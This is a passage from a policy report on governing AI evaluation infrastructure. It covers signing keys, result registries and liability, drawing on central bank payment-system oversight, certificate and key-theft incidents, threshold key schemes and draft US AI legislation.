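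If a test turned out to be faulty, the registry would need to warn its users within hours, but three key holders in different countries might take days to agree. One solution is to let any single holder suspend an entry for a few days, while still requiring three to issue an entry or withdraw it permanently. A holder could abuse this power to embarrass a rival, but only until the suspension expired.

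Involving outsiders can also speed up the response to an incident if the parties agree on terms beforehand. The investigators' first visit to OpenAI began on 29 July, more than two weeks after the main events they studied. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators already working inside a company could start sooner, because they would know its systems and have legal agreements in place.

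## Whether operators can judge their own systems: evidence from central banks

If AISI ran a signing service with one team and assessed it with another, it would be copying central banks. Most central banks run the system through which their country's banks pay one another. Many also judge whether payment systems are safe, including the one they run, and they have written rules for keeping the two jobs apart. Several of their systems have failed publicly, and those failures give some evidence of how honestly an operator reports on itself.

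### Why central banks do both jobs

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the first bank owes the second. Banks settle large debts of this kind by moving money between their accounts at the central bank. They prefer this money to a commercial bank's because a central bank cannot run out of its own currency. The central bank has to keep those accounts anyway, so it usually also runs the computer system that moves money between them. This system is called a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system because it settles each payment individually and immediately.

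Oversight grew out of the same responsibility. The Eurosystem consists of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of countries that use the euro. The EU treaty gives it the task of promoting the "smooth operation of payment systems". The ECB's *Eurosystem oversight policy framework* (2015) explains that operators need watching because much of the harm from a failure falls on other people, so an operator may not take enough care, especially if it expects the state to rescue it. Payment systems also tend towards monopoly, which makes it hard for users to leave a bad one. A shared registry of AI evaluation results could have both problems.

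Running a system gives the Eurosystem what the framework calls "the most immediate and powerful tools" for making it safe. An overseer can only collect information, assess it and press for changes. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 did not mention oversight by name, because central bankers were only beginning to see it as a separate job. The Eurosystem's double role as both operator and overseer is partly a product of history, so the fact that it has lasted is weak evidence that anyone compared it with the alternatives and preferred it.

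### The same standards, with exceptions

In April 2012 two international committees, one of central banks and one of securities regulators, published the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures. The 24 principles replaced three earlier sets of guidance, according to Central Banking's *CPSS and Iosco set out central bank responsibilities for FMIs*. They cover matters such as governance, financial reserves and access. Under the principles, BTW Media reports, a system should be able to resume critical work within two hours of an operational failure and complete settlement by the end of the day.

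The Principles tell central banks to apply the "same standards" to their own systems as to similar private ones. CPMI-IOSCO's *Application of the Principles for financial market infrastructures to central bank FMIs* (2015) sets out the main exceptions:

- Governance: If the system is an internal function of the central bank, the Principles do not dictate who sits on the bank's governing body or what that body does.
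- Closure: The central bank does not need a plan for recovering from financial failure or winding the system down, because it can keep the system going even in extreme circumstances. If it chooses to close the system, it should plan for an orderly and transparent end.
- Reserves: It does not have to set aside money to cover business losses, because of its "inherent financial soundness".
- Policy: It stays free to decide who can have an account, whom it lends to and what security it accepts.

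In the euro area, an ECB regulation gives the Principles legal force. Since 2014 it has applied both to the Eurosystem's own system and to private ones such as EURO1, as Mondo Visione reported. A&O Shearman's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1355 on oversight of systemically important payment systems* (2025) notes that the latest version still exempts Eurosystem-run systems from some requirements. An ECB draft listed exemptions from specific rules on governance, wind-down plans, equity, collateral and investment risk, on the grounds that the ECB's Governing Council had adopted its own requirements in the same areas. Most of the exemptions have a sensible basis, but the ECB writes the rules for its private competitors and also decides which of those rules to follow itself, which a private operator could not do.

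### Three ways to divide the jobs

The Eurosystem has the most elaborate separation. Its TARGET Services include T2, which settles large payments and replaced TARGET2 in 2023; T2S, which settles securities trades; and TIPS, which handles instant payments. The central banks of Germany, Spain, France and Italy operate the services, and an internal body, the Market Infrastructure Board, manages them under a legal text from the ECB.

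The staff who oversee the systems are separate from those who run them, with their own units and direct managers. The ECB leads the oversight of the large-value system, with help from the national central banks. According to the ECB's framework, the separation limits conflicts of interest and protects the information that private payment systems provide when they are assessed. An AI institute would have the same problem if it ran an enclave service while assessing a rival one, since its engineers would have an obvious interest in how the rival service worked.

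The separation ends at the Governing Council, to which both the Market Infrastructure Board and the overseers report. The ECB's *Oversight* page lists legal powers to order corrections and impose sanctions on payment systems that break the rules. But fining T2 would mean one part of the Eurosystem paying another, so the overseers' influence over T2 depends mainly on whether the Governing Council listens to them.

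The Bank of England unified control of a payment system, whereas the plans for AI infrastructure would divide control. CHAPS is the UK's system for high-value payments, such as house purchases. Until November 2017, a company owned by its member banks set the rules, while the Bank ran the RTGS system on which the payments settled. The Bank then took over the whole of CHAPS, arguing that neither organisation could manage the risks from end to end while both were in charge.

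The change also weakened the legal basis for supervision. The Bank had statutory powers over the old company, but it supervises its own running of CHAPS voluntarily, to the standard it applies to comparable private systems. A separate directorate carries out the supervision, and the board that directs CHAPS includes members from outside the Bank.

Brazil's central bank has gone furthest in combining roles. It designed the instant payment system Pix and launched it in November 2020. It now writes the rules for Pix, runs the settlement system and the directory that links phone numbers to accounts, and supervises the banks and payment companies that use it. It also required institutions with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to join. This gave Pix nearly universal coverage from the start, which would have been hard to achieve with a voluntary scheme.

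However, a body with all these powers struggles to prove that it treats competitors fairly. In June 2020, five months before Pix launched, the central bank suspended a payment service that WhatsApp had just introduced with Visa and Mastercard. It said it needed to assess the effects on competition and safety, and approved the service in March 2021, when Pix was already running. The concerns may have been genuine, but the delay also helped the central bank's own product. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, including whether Brazil favours government-developed payment services. The same month, news broke of a large theft through a company that connected banks to Pix, and the central bank had to respond as operator, rule-maker and supervisor at once.

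| | TARGET Services | CHAPS | Pix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | ECB Governing Council | Bank of England | Central Bank of Brazil |
| Operates | Four national central banks, under the Market Infrastructure Board | Bank of England, under a board with outside members | Central Bank of Brazil |
| Oversees | Separate staff at the ECB and national central banks | Separate directorate of the Bank | Other departments of the central bank |
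| Common superior | Governing Council | The Bank's governor and its governing body, the Court | The central bank's board |

### The settlement failure of October 2014

On 20 October 2014 the Bank of England's RTGS system stopped working for about nine hours. Staff made the most urgent payments by hand, and the Bank kept the system open into the evening to clear the rest. Some people completing house purchases had to wait much of the day.

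The Bank commissioned Deloitte to investigate and published the review in March 2015. Deloitte found that the Bank had introduced software defects when it added new functions in 2013 and 2014, and that routine maintenance had triggered them. The Bank accepted the recommendations, which covered testing, crisis management and other matters. It later replaced the core of the system, and the new core went live in April 2025.

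The defects had been in the system for months or longer before the outage revealed them, so neither the Bank's operators nor its internal checks had caught them. The Bank was candid once the failure was public, but that gives little reason to believe it would have found the defects without an outage.

### The TARGET incidents of 2020

The Eurosystem had five major IT incidents in 2020. The worst began at about 14:40 on 23 October, when TARGET2 stopped settling payments. Five days later, the ECB attributed the outage to a software defect in another company's network equipment (Central Banking, *ECB says Target2 outage was caused by third-party network device*).

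BTW Media, drawing on the ECB's published documents, describes how the defect caused so much trouble. Engineers preparing for network work that weekend changed a setting, which destabilised both sites in the region then running the system. The emergency payment module was also unavailable. Managers spent almost six hours trying to recover within that region before deciding to switch to Italy, and full processing of payment messages did not resume until about 01:20. The system rejected more than 900 payments worth about €12 billion in total, though that sum was not a loss.

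The ECB put the outage at "almost 10 hours", according to Mondo Visione's *ECB Announces Independent Review Of Payments System Outage* (2020). Euronews (2021) reports 11 hours. The difference depends mostly on which stage of the recovery counts as the end. Both figures far exceed the two hours the rules allow, but BTW Media found no public decision penalising anyone for the outage.

The ECB hired Deloitte, the firm that had reviewed the Bank of England's failure. The review covered all five incidents, and the ECB (2021) published it in July with a commitment to follow its 18 recommendations. The public version left out security details and confidential information but was still embarrassing. It listed 40 problems, 17 of them high priority, and found that engineers had no proper environment for testing network changes, so important changes could go straight into the live system.

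The Eurosystem's own overseers initially found that TARGET2's design observed all the relevant international principles (ECB, 2009). They were judging the design of a new system, while Deloitte was judging how people ran it more than a decade later, so Deloitte's list does not necessarily mean the overseers were wrong.

BTW Media reports that the review found some issues the overseers had already raised had taken too long to close, which is more useful evidence for judging functional separation. The in-house assessors had therefore noticed at least some of the faults and told the operators, but they lacked the power to get them fixed quickly. Critics of self-review tend to overlook this problem when they concentrate on whether assessors will look for faults at all.

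The Eurosystem's response combined recommendations from Deloitte, the overseers and the internal auditors, and eventually came to 155 actions. When the operators reported that an action was complete, the overseers and auditors examined the evidence. By the end of March 2022 they had reviewed 79 actions, accepted 58 and sent 21 back for more evidence or improvement. These in-house assessors were not simply approving their colleagues' work, since they sent back more than a quarter of what they reviewed. But the action plan was public and an outside firm had already listed the problems, which probably made it easier to be strict.

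Progress was slow after that. In June 2025 one of the 155 actions was still unfinished, and the Governing Council ended the annual progress reports and left internal auditors to monitor it (ECB, 2025). In December 2021 the Council had also requested a review of how the Eurosystem governs TARGET Services, but it did not receive the review until August 2025. The ECB (2025) said the review contained measures for improvement, but did not list them, and said a report on carrying them out was due in 2027.

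### The T2 outage of February 2025

T2 failed again on 27 February 2025. Regulation Tomorrow (2025), summarising a statement by the EU's securities regulator, reports that T2 and T2S slowed and then became unavailable, and gives the times 08:07 and 10:15. Service resumed after 18:00. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* says T2 was unavailable for around 10 hours and T2S for around eight. Early news reports put the interruption at about seven hours.

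A piece of storage hardware and the mechanism meant to take over from it had failed at the same time, which the supplier called unprecedented. Technicians first suspected the database, so managers delayed switching to the other site while they checked that the data were sound. This precaution would have been reasonable if the diagnosis had been right, but it lengthened the outage. An emergency channel did carry critical payments, which was an improvement on 2020.

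On the day of the failure, the ECB blamed a hardware defect. The next day it said it had first suspected the database and then traced the problem to "an infrastructure component", according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament committee that oversees the ECB, said it was inexcusable not to have a backup that could take over instantly. An ECB official replied that the hardware had several backups and that the bank was investigating why they had not worked, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). Representatives of four of the Parliament's eight political groups said the failure raised questions about the ECB's ability to run a digital euro, according to Brussels Signal's *New doubts over digital-euro plan after ECB outage*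 (2025).

This time the ECB's Executive Board asked the Market Infrastructure Board, which manages the service, to analyse the failure and write an action plan, rather than first hiring an outside investigator. The resulting public report set out 20 actions on monitoring, continuity, decision-making and communication, and the operators had completed most of them by the end of the year. The supplier issued updates to fix the vulnerability, and the annual outside audit of T2S was due to assess the changes.

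The investigation covered the operators' decisions as well as the hardware, and the annual report openly links the wrong diagnosis to the delay in switching to the other site. But the people who ran the service controlled the first account of why it failed. The 2020 arrangement gave outsiders more reason for confidence, because Deloitte examined the operators' habits across several incidents and found weaknesses that no single failure would have exposed.

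T2 went down again in the early hours of 29 June and 6 July 2026, the second time for about 40 minutes. According to Euronext, the ECB blamed both outages on a recent software update. Changes to live systems therefore still cause failures six years after the incidents that led to the reforms, although the new outages were much shorter.

### How far an outage tests candour

The Eurosystem also publishes information about small failures, which it is under less pressure to disclose. In February 2025, Writzl told a group of T2 users why the system had started a new business day late on 9 January (*Operational matters*, 2025). The cause was a mistake with dates made while the bank was preparing to add the Danish currency. The annual report records 43 incidents on T2 in 2025, two of which had major effects on users.

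But an operator can be honest about individual failures and still present its overall record favourably. The same annual report puts T2's technical availability for 2025 at 99.8%, above the target of 99.7%, even though T2 was down for around 10 hours in one day. These figures are compatible because the target allows roughly 12 hours of downtime a year, based on a normal operating day of about 16 hours. The report explains what the measure leaves out, but an operator that reports on its own performance has some freedom to choose a standard it can meet.

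The larger limitation is that nobody can hide an outage of this size. Banks notice within minutes that their payments have stopped, and the press finds out soon afterwards. An operator loses little by being candid when the facts are already known. Users of an AI registry would also notice if it went offline, but the service would appear to be working normally if it accepted a forged attestation or left out a failed test. The central banks' record is therefore better evidence of how an evaluator would handle a breakdown than of whether it would disclose a false result that only it knew about.

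An assessor can partly deal with this by running tests instead of waiting for failures. For example, it could submit altered attestations to a registry without telling the operators and record how many the registry accepted. The assessor's director could not easily dismiss the results as a difference of opinion.

### The Federal Reserve's competition with private systems

An evaluator that runs a service may also compete with private firms, as the US Federal Reserve does with FedNow, the instant payment system it launched in July 2023. The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, had been running a private instant payment system called RTP since 2017, and it argued that the country did not need a second system. Many smaller banks supported the Federal Reserve because they did not want to depend on a network that their larger competitors owned. The Federal Reserve's board approved the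 project in 2019, with one governor voting against.

The Federal Reserve was proposing to compete with a company whose owners it supervised. The main legal protection is the Monetary Control Act of 1980, which requires the Federal Reserve to charge fees for its payment services. Over the long run, those fees must cover its actual costs plus the additional costs a private firm would have, such as taxes and a return for investors. Without this rule, the Federal Reserve could use its other income to undercut any competitor.

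The cost-recovery rule depends on accurate accounting. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the Federal Reserve's payment business. It found that competition from the Federal Reserve benefited customers, but wanted additional reviews of whether the Federal Reserve's cost figures were accurate. That review predates FedNow, which the Federal Reserve expected to need longer than the usual ten years to recover its costs. The longer period weakens the rule's discipline, because a private firm could go out of business while it waited.

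According to the TARGET annual report, the Eurosystem aims for T2's fees to cover the costs of its settlement service by March 2033, ten years after T2 began. The fees brought in less than planned in T2's first two years, but T2 made a surplus of about €1 million in 2025. TIPS has lost money every year since it started, including €1.8 million in 2025. The Eurosystem doesn't try to recover the costs of services it considers necessary for monetary policy.

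AISI's testing software, Inspect, raises a milder form of the same issue, because firms that sell similar tools must compete with a free one. That is easier to defend when anyone can copy the software and build a business on it. A free, government-run enclave service would be harder to compete with, particularly if the institute that ran it also advised public buyers on which tests to accept. Charging the full cost would help private providers survive but keep out small evaluators, which a public service should help. A government could charge the full cost and give those evaluators grants to spend with the provider of their choice.

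### Powers and income that AI institutes lack

The Principles' exceptions for central banks indicate where the comparison fails. A central bank doesn't need a wind-down plan because it can always afford to keep its payment system running, but AISI and its American counterpart depend on their governments' budget decisions. If either ran a signing service, it would need everything the Principles normally require of a private operator, including money set aside and a plan for who would take over the keys and records if it closed.

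Central banks also have legal authority. The ECB can make binding rules for payment systems in the euro area, and Brazil's central bank could order large institutions to join Pix. AISI cannot make a developer submit a model, so a developer that disliked its registry could stay out.

The most important difference is that a central bank has a strong reason to run the main settlement system, because the system moves balances in the central bank's own books. Nobody else could take over the whole job without taking over those accounts. An evaluator has no comparable reason to run an enclave or a registry. The closest equivalent is its signature on its own findings, which no other body can give on its behalf. Each evaluator therefore has a reason to hold the key that signs its own reports, but others can run the computers where the tests take place and the registry where the results appear.

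An AI institute could copy central banks' procedures more easily than their status. Without a central bank's powers, it could still put its assessors under separate managers, publish the cause of each incident, bring in an outside reviewer after a serious one, and let someone other than the operators decide when a repair is finished. The experience of TARGET2 suggests also setting a published deadline for the operators to act on each fault the assessors report, and letting the assessors say publicly when it has passed.

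## Who bears the loss when keys are stolen, lost or misused

An evaluator that left registries and enclaves to other bodies would still need a key to sign its own reports. A registry operator would hold a key that many more people relied on. Either key could fail in three ways:

- Theft: Somebody else gains the use of the key and signs false results, which then pass every check.
- Loss: The holder can no longer use the key. If it is a signing key, people can still check old results but nobody can sign new ones. If it is a decryption key, encrypted results become unreadable.
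- Wrong result: The rightful key signs something untrue, because of a mistake, a trick or dishonesty.

All three have happened in other fields, and much of the loss fell on people who had no control over the key.

### The forged certificates of 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, signed statements that let a web browser confirm it has reached the real website. An American security firm, VASCO, bought it in January 2011. That June an intruder entered its network, and in July the intruder began issuing false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted at least 531 of them. DigiNotar kept its keys in hardware designed never to release them, but the hardware was switched on, so anyone who controlled the network could use it to sign without copying the keys.

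DigiNotar found false certificates on 19 July and revoked the ones it knew about, but it missed one for Google and did not warn the public. At the end of August a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the expected keys for Google's sites. By then users at about 300,000 internet addresses, most of them in Iran, had encountered the false certificate. Whoever held it could have read their email.

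The Dutch government also used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites. On 3 September it withdrew trust in all of the certificates and took over running the company's systems. Public bodies had to find replacements quickly, and Microsoft delayed a security update in the Netherlands to keep government sites working in the meantime. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

VASCO lost its investment. The Dutch state paid for the takeover and much of the replacement work, and DigiNotar's other customers had to buy new certificates elsewhere. The people in Iran had probably never heard of DigiNotar, and there is no sign that anyone compensated them. DigiNotar had passed its regular audits.

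### A lost key and a sold password

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for cryptographers, lost an election result in 2025. Its online voting system encrypted each vote, and three trustees each held part of the decryption key. Counting the votes required all three parts, so that no two trustees could secretly read the ballots. After voting closed in November, one trustee turned out to have irretrievably lost their part, which the association blamed on an honest human mistake. It reran the election, with voting open until 20 December, under a new rule that any two trustees could decrypt the result.

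The second vote took time from the members and from the volunteers who ran it. An evaluator could suffer a similar loss. In the Google pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, so losing its key would have meant repeating the test, which would have been possible only if Google agreed to supply the model again.

The July 2025 theft in Brazil was much more expensive. C&M Software connects smaller financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including Pix. According to Brazilian police, one of its employees sold his login details for R$5,000 and took another R$10,000 for further help (about $2,700 in all). The thieves then used the credentials of C&M's customers to send payment orders, which the central bank's systems processed as genuine. One customer, BMP, lost R$541 million (roughly $100 million). Estimates of the total loss ranged from about R$800 million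 to R$1 billion.

This case combines theft with misuse, because an insider sold the access. The false orders carried the right credentials, and the thieves did not break any cryptography or enter the central bank's own systems.

The money came from accounts that the institutions kept at the central bank to settle payments with one another, so the first losses fell on those institutions, which had chosen C&M as their supplier. The central bank, which had let C&M connect, lost no money. BMP said it could cover its loss and that its customers had lost nothing. Police froze R$270 million. In September the central bank raised the minimum capital for suppliers like C&M to R$15 million, less than 3% of what BMP alone had lost.

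### Valid signatures on wrong results

A wrong result is the hardest failure to notice in AI evaluation. The scoring software may have a bug, or the developer may submit a different model from the one it sells, and the signature on the result will still be valid.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, looks at this problem in signed logs of AI agents' actions. The signature shows that the software which wrote the log held the key, but not which model was running. Sokolov proposes tying each entry to a fresh attestation from the hardware. In a small trial, a verifier accepted a good record and flagged a changed model fingerprint, an old attestation presented as new, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine attestation. The trial used an emulated security chip, so it tested the procedure but not the strength of any real hardware.

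Laws can leave the same gap. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* (2026), a Canary Institute commentary, points out that the draft Great American AI Act would require developers to hire licensed evaluators but would not ensure that customers receive the weights those evaluators assessed. A genuine report could therefore describe a different model, and a customer harmed by the switch would have no forged signature to cite as evidence. The commentary suggests that developers register a fingerprint of the assessed weights and that auditors certify that the weights provided to customers match it.

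### Repairing a compromised registry

If a thief copied the signing key of a registry of evaluation results, the operator would have to do four things.

The first step is to detect the forgery. A forged entry looks genuine to an insurer, so the evaluators named on entries are best placed to spot it. They can do so if the registry publishes every entry in a log that the operator can add to but not edit, and if each evaluator regularly compares the log with its own records. Google's engineers developed such a system for web certificates, called Certificate Transparency, partly in response to DigiNotar. Relying parties also have to refuse any entry missing from the log. Otherwise the thief can show a forgery directly to one victim without any evaluator seeing it.

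The operator then revokes the key by announcing that nobody should accept it, and relying parties' software has to pick up the announcement. DigiNotar's service for checking certificates worked from a list of bad ones, so it returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of, including forgeries. A registry should instead confirm only entries it has on record as good. After revocation, relying parties also need to know which older entries were signed before the theft. The date written on an entry doesn't show this, because a thief can write any date. An entry's position in the public log is better evidence, as is a time stamp from a separate body with its own key.

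The third job is to issue a new key. The operator has to send the public half to relying parties through a channel the thief does not control, then sign the surviving entries again. This is much easier if evaluators signed their own reports before submitting them, because the operator can rebuild the registry from those originals.

Re-checking past results will probably take the longest. Entries that match an evaluator's own signed records can go straight back into the registry, and entries that an evaluator disowns should come out, with a warning to anyone who looked them up. Others will be harder to classify, for instance because the evaluator has closed or kept poor records. Sokolov's labels would help with these. An attestation is "contested" if the evidence contradicts the claim, and "expired" if it is stale or the supporting key has lapsed. An insurer should treat a contested entry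 as a warning about the model, but an expired one only means someone needs to check again.

Repeating the test may not show whether the score was forged. AI models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run gives different answers and perhaps a slightly different score. Sokolov notes that an outsider who reruns a model this way cannot reproduce the original output. A large gap between the two scores would suggest forgery, but a small one would prove little. The developer might also have withdrawn the model by then.

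The records needed for this work may exist in the United States if Congress passes *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would require developers and IVOs to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years. An IVO would also have seven days to tell the licensing authority that an earlier finding was no longer valid, and the developer would have another seven to respond. Those deadlines suit a model whose risks have changed, but they are too slow for a stolen key, which a thief can use within hours. EU rules give providers of electronic signature services 24 hours to report a significant security incident to the authorities.

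### Broken chips and weaker algorithms

An attested evaluation depends on keys inside the chips as well as the operator's own key, so an operator can lose control of results even if nobody steals its key. In 2025, several groups of academic researchers extracted attestation keys from commercial enclaves. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. The attacks required physical access to the machine, and enclaves do not guarantee protection against attackers who have it.

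The finding is most troubling for whoever hosts the enclave, because the host always has physical access. If a forged attestation appeared, the host would be an obvious suspect and would struggle to prove its innocence with evidence from the same hardware. An evaluator that ran the machines would face the same suspicion.

No technical fix is likely soon. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers among the problems that still need research. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because nobody can make it completely tamper-proof. Seals and cameras on an enclave server would at least help establish who had opened it, but somebody independent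 of the host would have to inspect them.

The algorithms behind the keys can fail too. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, reports that each company has found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms and says the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to switch to them by mid-2027.

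This matters more for a registry than for an ordinary website, which can simply replace its old certificate, because people may need to check a signed evaluation for years. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require large developers to keep certain audit reports for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. If someone learned to forge signatures made with an old algorithm, they could create convincing reports dated years earlier.

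An attacker who breaks the algorithm works out the secret key from the public one, no matter how many people share the secret or how well they guard it. The operator has to add signatures under a newer algorithm while the old ones are still trustworthy, and to place dated fingerprints of the whole registry with other bodies. It can do both now, without knowing which algorithms are weak. Replacing the keys in chips is harder, because the operator depends on the manufacturer for new certificates and possibly for new chips.

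### How much protection a shared key gives

Threshold control, in which several holders must act together, protects well against theft and loss if the holders' failures are independent. For illustration, the table assumes that each holder has a 2% chance per year of having its share stolen and a separate 2% chance of losing it.

| Rule for signing | Yearly chance that thieves can sign | Yearly chance that the holders cannot sign |
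|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 2% |
| All three of three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Under the two-of-three rule, thieves succeed if they steal two shares or all three. The chance of stealing exactly two is 3 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.1176%. The chance of stealing all three adds 0.0008%, for a total of about 0.12%, roughly a seventeenth of the risk with one holder.

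Requiring all three shares makes theft extremely unlikely, but losing one share is then enough to stop everything. If each holder has a 98% chance of keeping their share, the chance that all three do is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the arrangement fails 5.9% of the time. IACR had required all three shares, and its new rule slightly raises the risk of collusion but makes losing another election much less likely.

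The figures for theft probably understate the risk because thefts are often connected. Three key holders may use the same software, buy the same hardware or rely on the same contractor. Suppose each still has a 2% yearly chance of theft, but a quarter of that risk comes from a shared flaw that exposes all the holders at once. The chance that thieves can sign under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.12% to about 0.57%. Under the three-of-five rule it rises from 0.008% to about 0.5%, so the two extra holders add almost no protection. Choosing holders with different suppliers would help more than adding holders.

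A thief can also deceive key holders instead of stealing their keys. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves had tampered with the approvers' software, so the approvers saw a routine transfer while signing a different one.

Thefts in different years can also add up, because a thief who steals one share can keep it and wait for a second. If nobody replaces the shares for ten years, each holder has an 18% chance of theft in that time, and the chance that thieves end up with at least two of the three shares is about 8.8%. If the holders replace their shares every year, making the old ones useless, the ten-year risk is about 1.2%. Replacing shares is routine work that a busy research institute might easily put off.

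### Suing over one forged result

Suppose an insurer finds a registry entry stating that a model passed a cybersecurity test. The insurer covers a hospital that uses the model and pays out £5 million after the model causes a data breach. The entry turns out to have been forged with a stolen registry key. The insurer could sue the thief, but thieves are hard to find and often have no money left. Its chances of recovering the money from the registry's operator depend on who the operator is and where.

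In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer. AISI is part of a government department, so the insurer could sue the department if AISI had run the registry carelessly. However, English courts limit claims for purely financial loss. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords decided that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who had relied on the published accounts to buy shares. But in *Ministry of Housing and Local Government v Sharp* (1970), the Court of Appeal held a council liable after a clerk carelessly left a charge out of an official search certificate and a ministry lost money it was owed.

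A report AISI published for general information would be closer to the Caparo case. A registry that invited insurers to look up particular models would be closer to Sharp, and the insurer might win. AISI would therefore take on more legal risk by running such a registry than by publishing its own findings, though a clear disclaimer would reduce that risk.

The insurer would have a much weaker case against the American centre. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows some negligence claims against the federal government, but it excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple bought a house after a federal agency carelessly overvalued it. The Supreme Court ruled that the exclusion covered careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so the couple could not recover their loss. An insurer that relied on a false federal registry entry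 would probably face the same objection. A second exclusion protects officials' policy judgements, which might include decisions about how much to spend on security.

EU law is more favourable to the insurer. The eIDAS regulation covers electronic signatures and related "trust services", and its Article 13 makes providers liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by failing to meet their duties under the regulation. Normally the injured party has to prove fault. If the provider has "qualified" status, which requires an audit and official approval, the law presumes fault and the provider has to disprove it. A provider can limit its liability by telling customers beforehand what the service is not for, as long as third parties can recognise those limits.

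A registry that signed entries on behalf of evaluators might count as a trust service, although nobody has tested this. Article 13 would then help an insurer whose loss came from a badly protected key. It would help much less if the signature was sound but the evaluator had tested the model badly, because the registry operator's duties concern the signature.

If a contractor ran the registry, the insurer would sue a company instead of a state, so rules protecting governments would matter less. The American government would also be harder to sue, because the Federal Tort Claims Act does not make it liable for its contractors' negligence. But the contractor might have little money, and DigiNotar's bankruptcy shows how quickly a company that depends on trust can fail. The government's contract would probably limit what the contractor owed it and include no promises to the insurer.

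The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. Under the text from Trahan's office, an IVO could subcontract part of an assessment but would remain fully responsible for the assessment and the report. The subcontractor would have to meet the same obligations for the work it did. The IVO therefore could not escape responsibility to the licensing authority by blaming a subcontractor, but the rule does not require the IVO to compensate outsiders.

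A joint body could be the hardest to sue. If five institutes shared the key without creating a legal entity, the insurer might have to work out which of them had been careless and sue in several countries. If governments created an international organisation instead, it would usually have some immunity from national courts, and its members might not have to pay its debts. The International Tin Council, through which governments supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords ruled in 1989 that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member states.

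### Immunity for licensed evaluators

Under the draft Great American AI Act, as Trahan's office published it, a licensed IVO would be immune from all federal and state claims for losses connected with a "catastrophic risk" materialising in a model it had audited. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A claimant would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until a court had considered any early request to dismiss the claim. An IVO that had followed the rules and the licensing authority's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

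The draft's immunity requires a link to a catastrophic risk, so it is narrower than the sponsors' description. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes IVOs as "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". The insurer in the example lost £5 million over an ordinary data breach, so the immunity would probably not block its claim. If the model had caused a catastrophe, the insurer could recover nothing from the IVO, even for wilful misconduct, because the misconduct exception covers only injury and death.

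The immunity belongs to the licensed IVO that audited the model, so a company that ran only the registry would not have it. Neither would an IVO whose registry had published another evaluator's false result. An IVO that handled both the audit and the registry could argue that the immunity covered both. The draft could therefore encourage evaluators to run the infrastructure themselves, which its sponsors may not have intended.

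Some immunity is arguably reasonable, because a single catastrophe could cost far more than any evaluator owns, and few organisations would accept that risk for an auditing fee. The draft takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the American law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and one passage still refers to a "covered countermeasure" given to the victim. That law also created a public fund to compensate injured people, but the summary of the AI draft mentions no equivalent, so the losses would stay with the victims.

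Immunity could also make careless auditing more attractive. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects that under the Illinois law, only the uncertain threat of later lawsuits will discourage developers from choosing lenient auditors, but thinks federal licensing rules could do better. If they did not, the draft would have removed much of the legal pressure on auditors as well.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed the draft, appears to keep the immunity. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, describes broad protection for licensed IVOs with a narrow right to sue.

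A more limited protection could reward operators for disclosing their failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes safe harbours, under which an organisation that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or immunity. These safe harbours exclude serious cases and bad faith. A registry operator could get this protection if it announced a stolen key within a day, and lose it if it stayed silent for almost six weeks, as DigiNotar did. The protection should probably cover fines but not compensation, because the relying parties have lost the same amount either way.

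Connecticut's pilot scheme could pass losses to people who never use a registry. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that an IVO has verified can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If that verification rested on a forged or mistaken result, a person injured by the company's AI system would face false evidence in court and might have no way to discover the problem.

### Insurance and guarantee funds

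Small operators with large liabilities are usually required to carry insurance. eIDAS requires a qualified provider to keep enough money or appropriate insurance to cover its liability under Article 13. In 2007, the certificate industry adopted a similar rule for certificates with the strictest identity checks. Most companies issuing them had to carry at least $5 million in professional liability insurance, and they could not cap their liability below $2,000 per user for each certificate.

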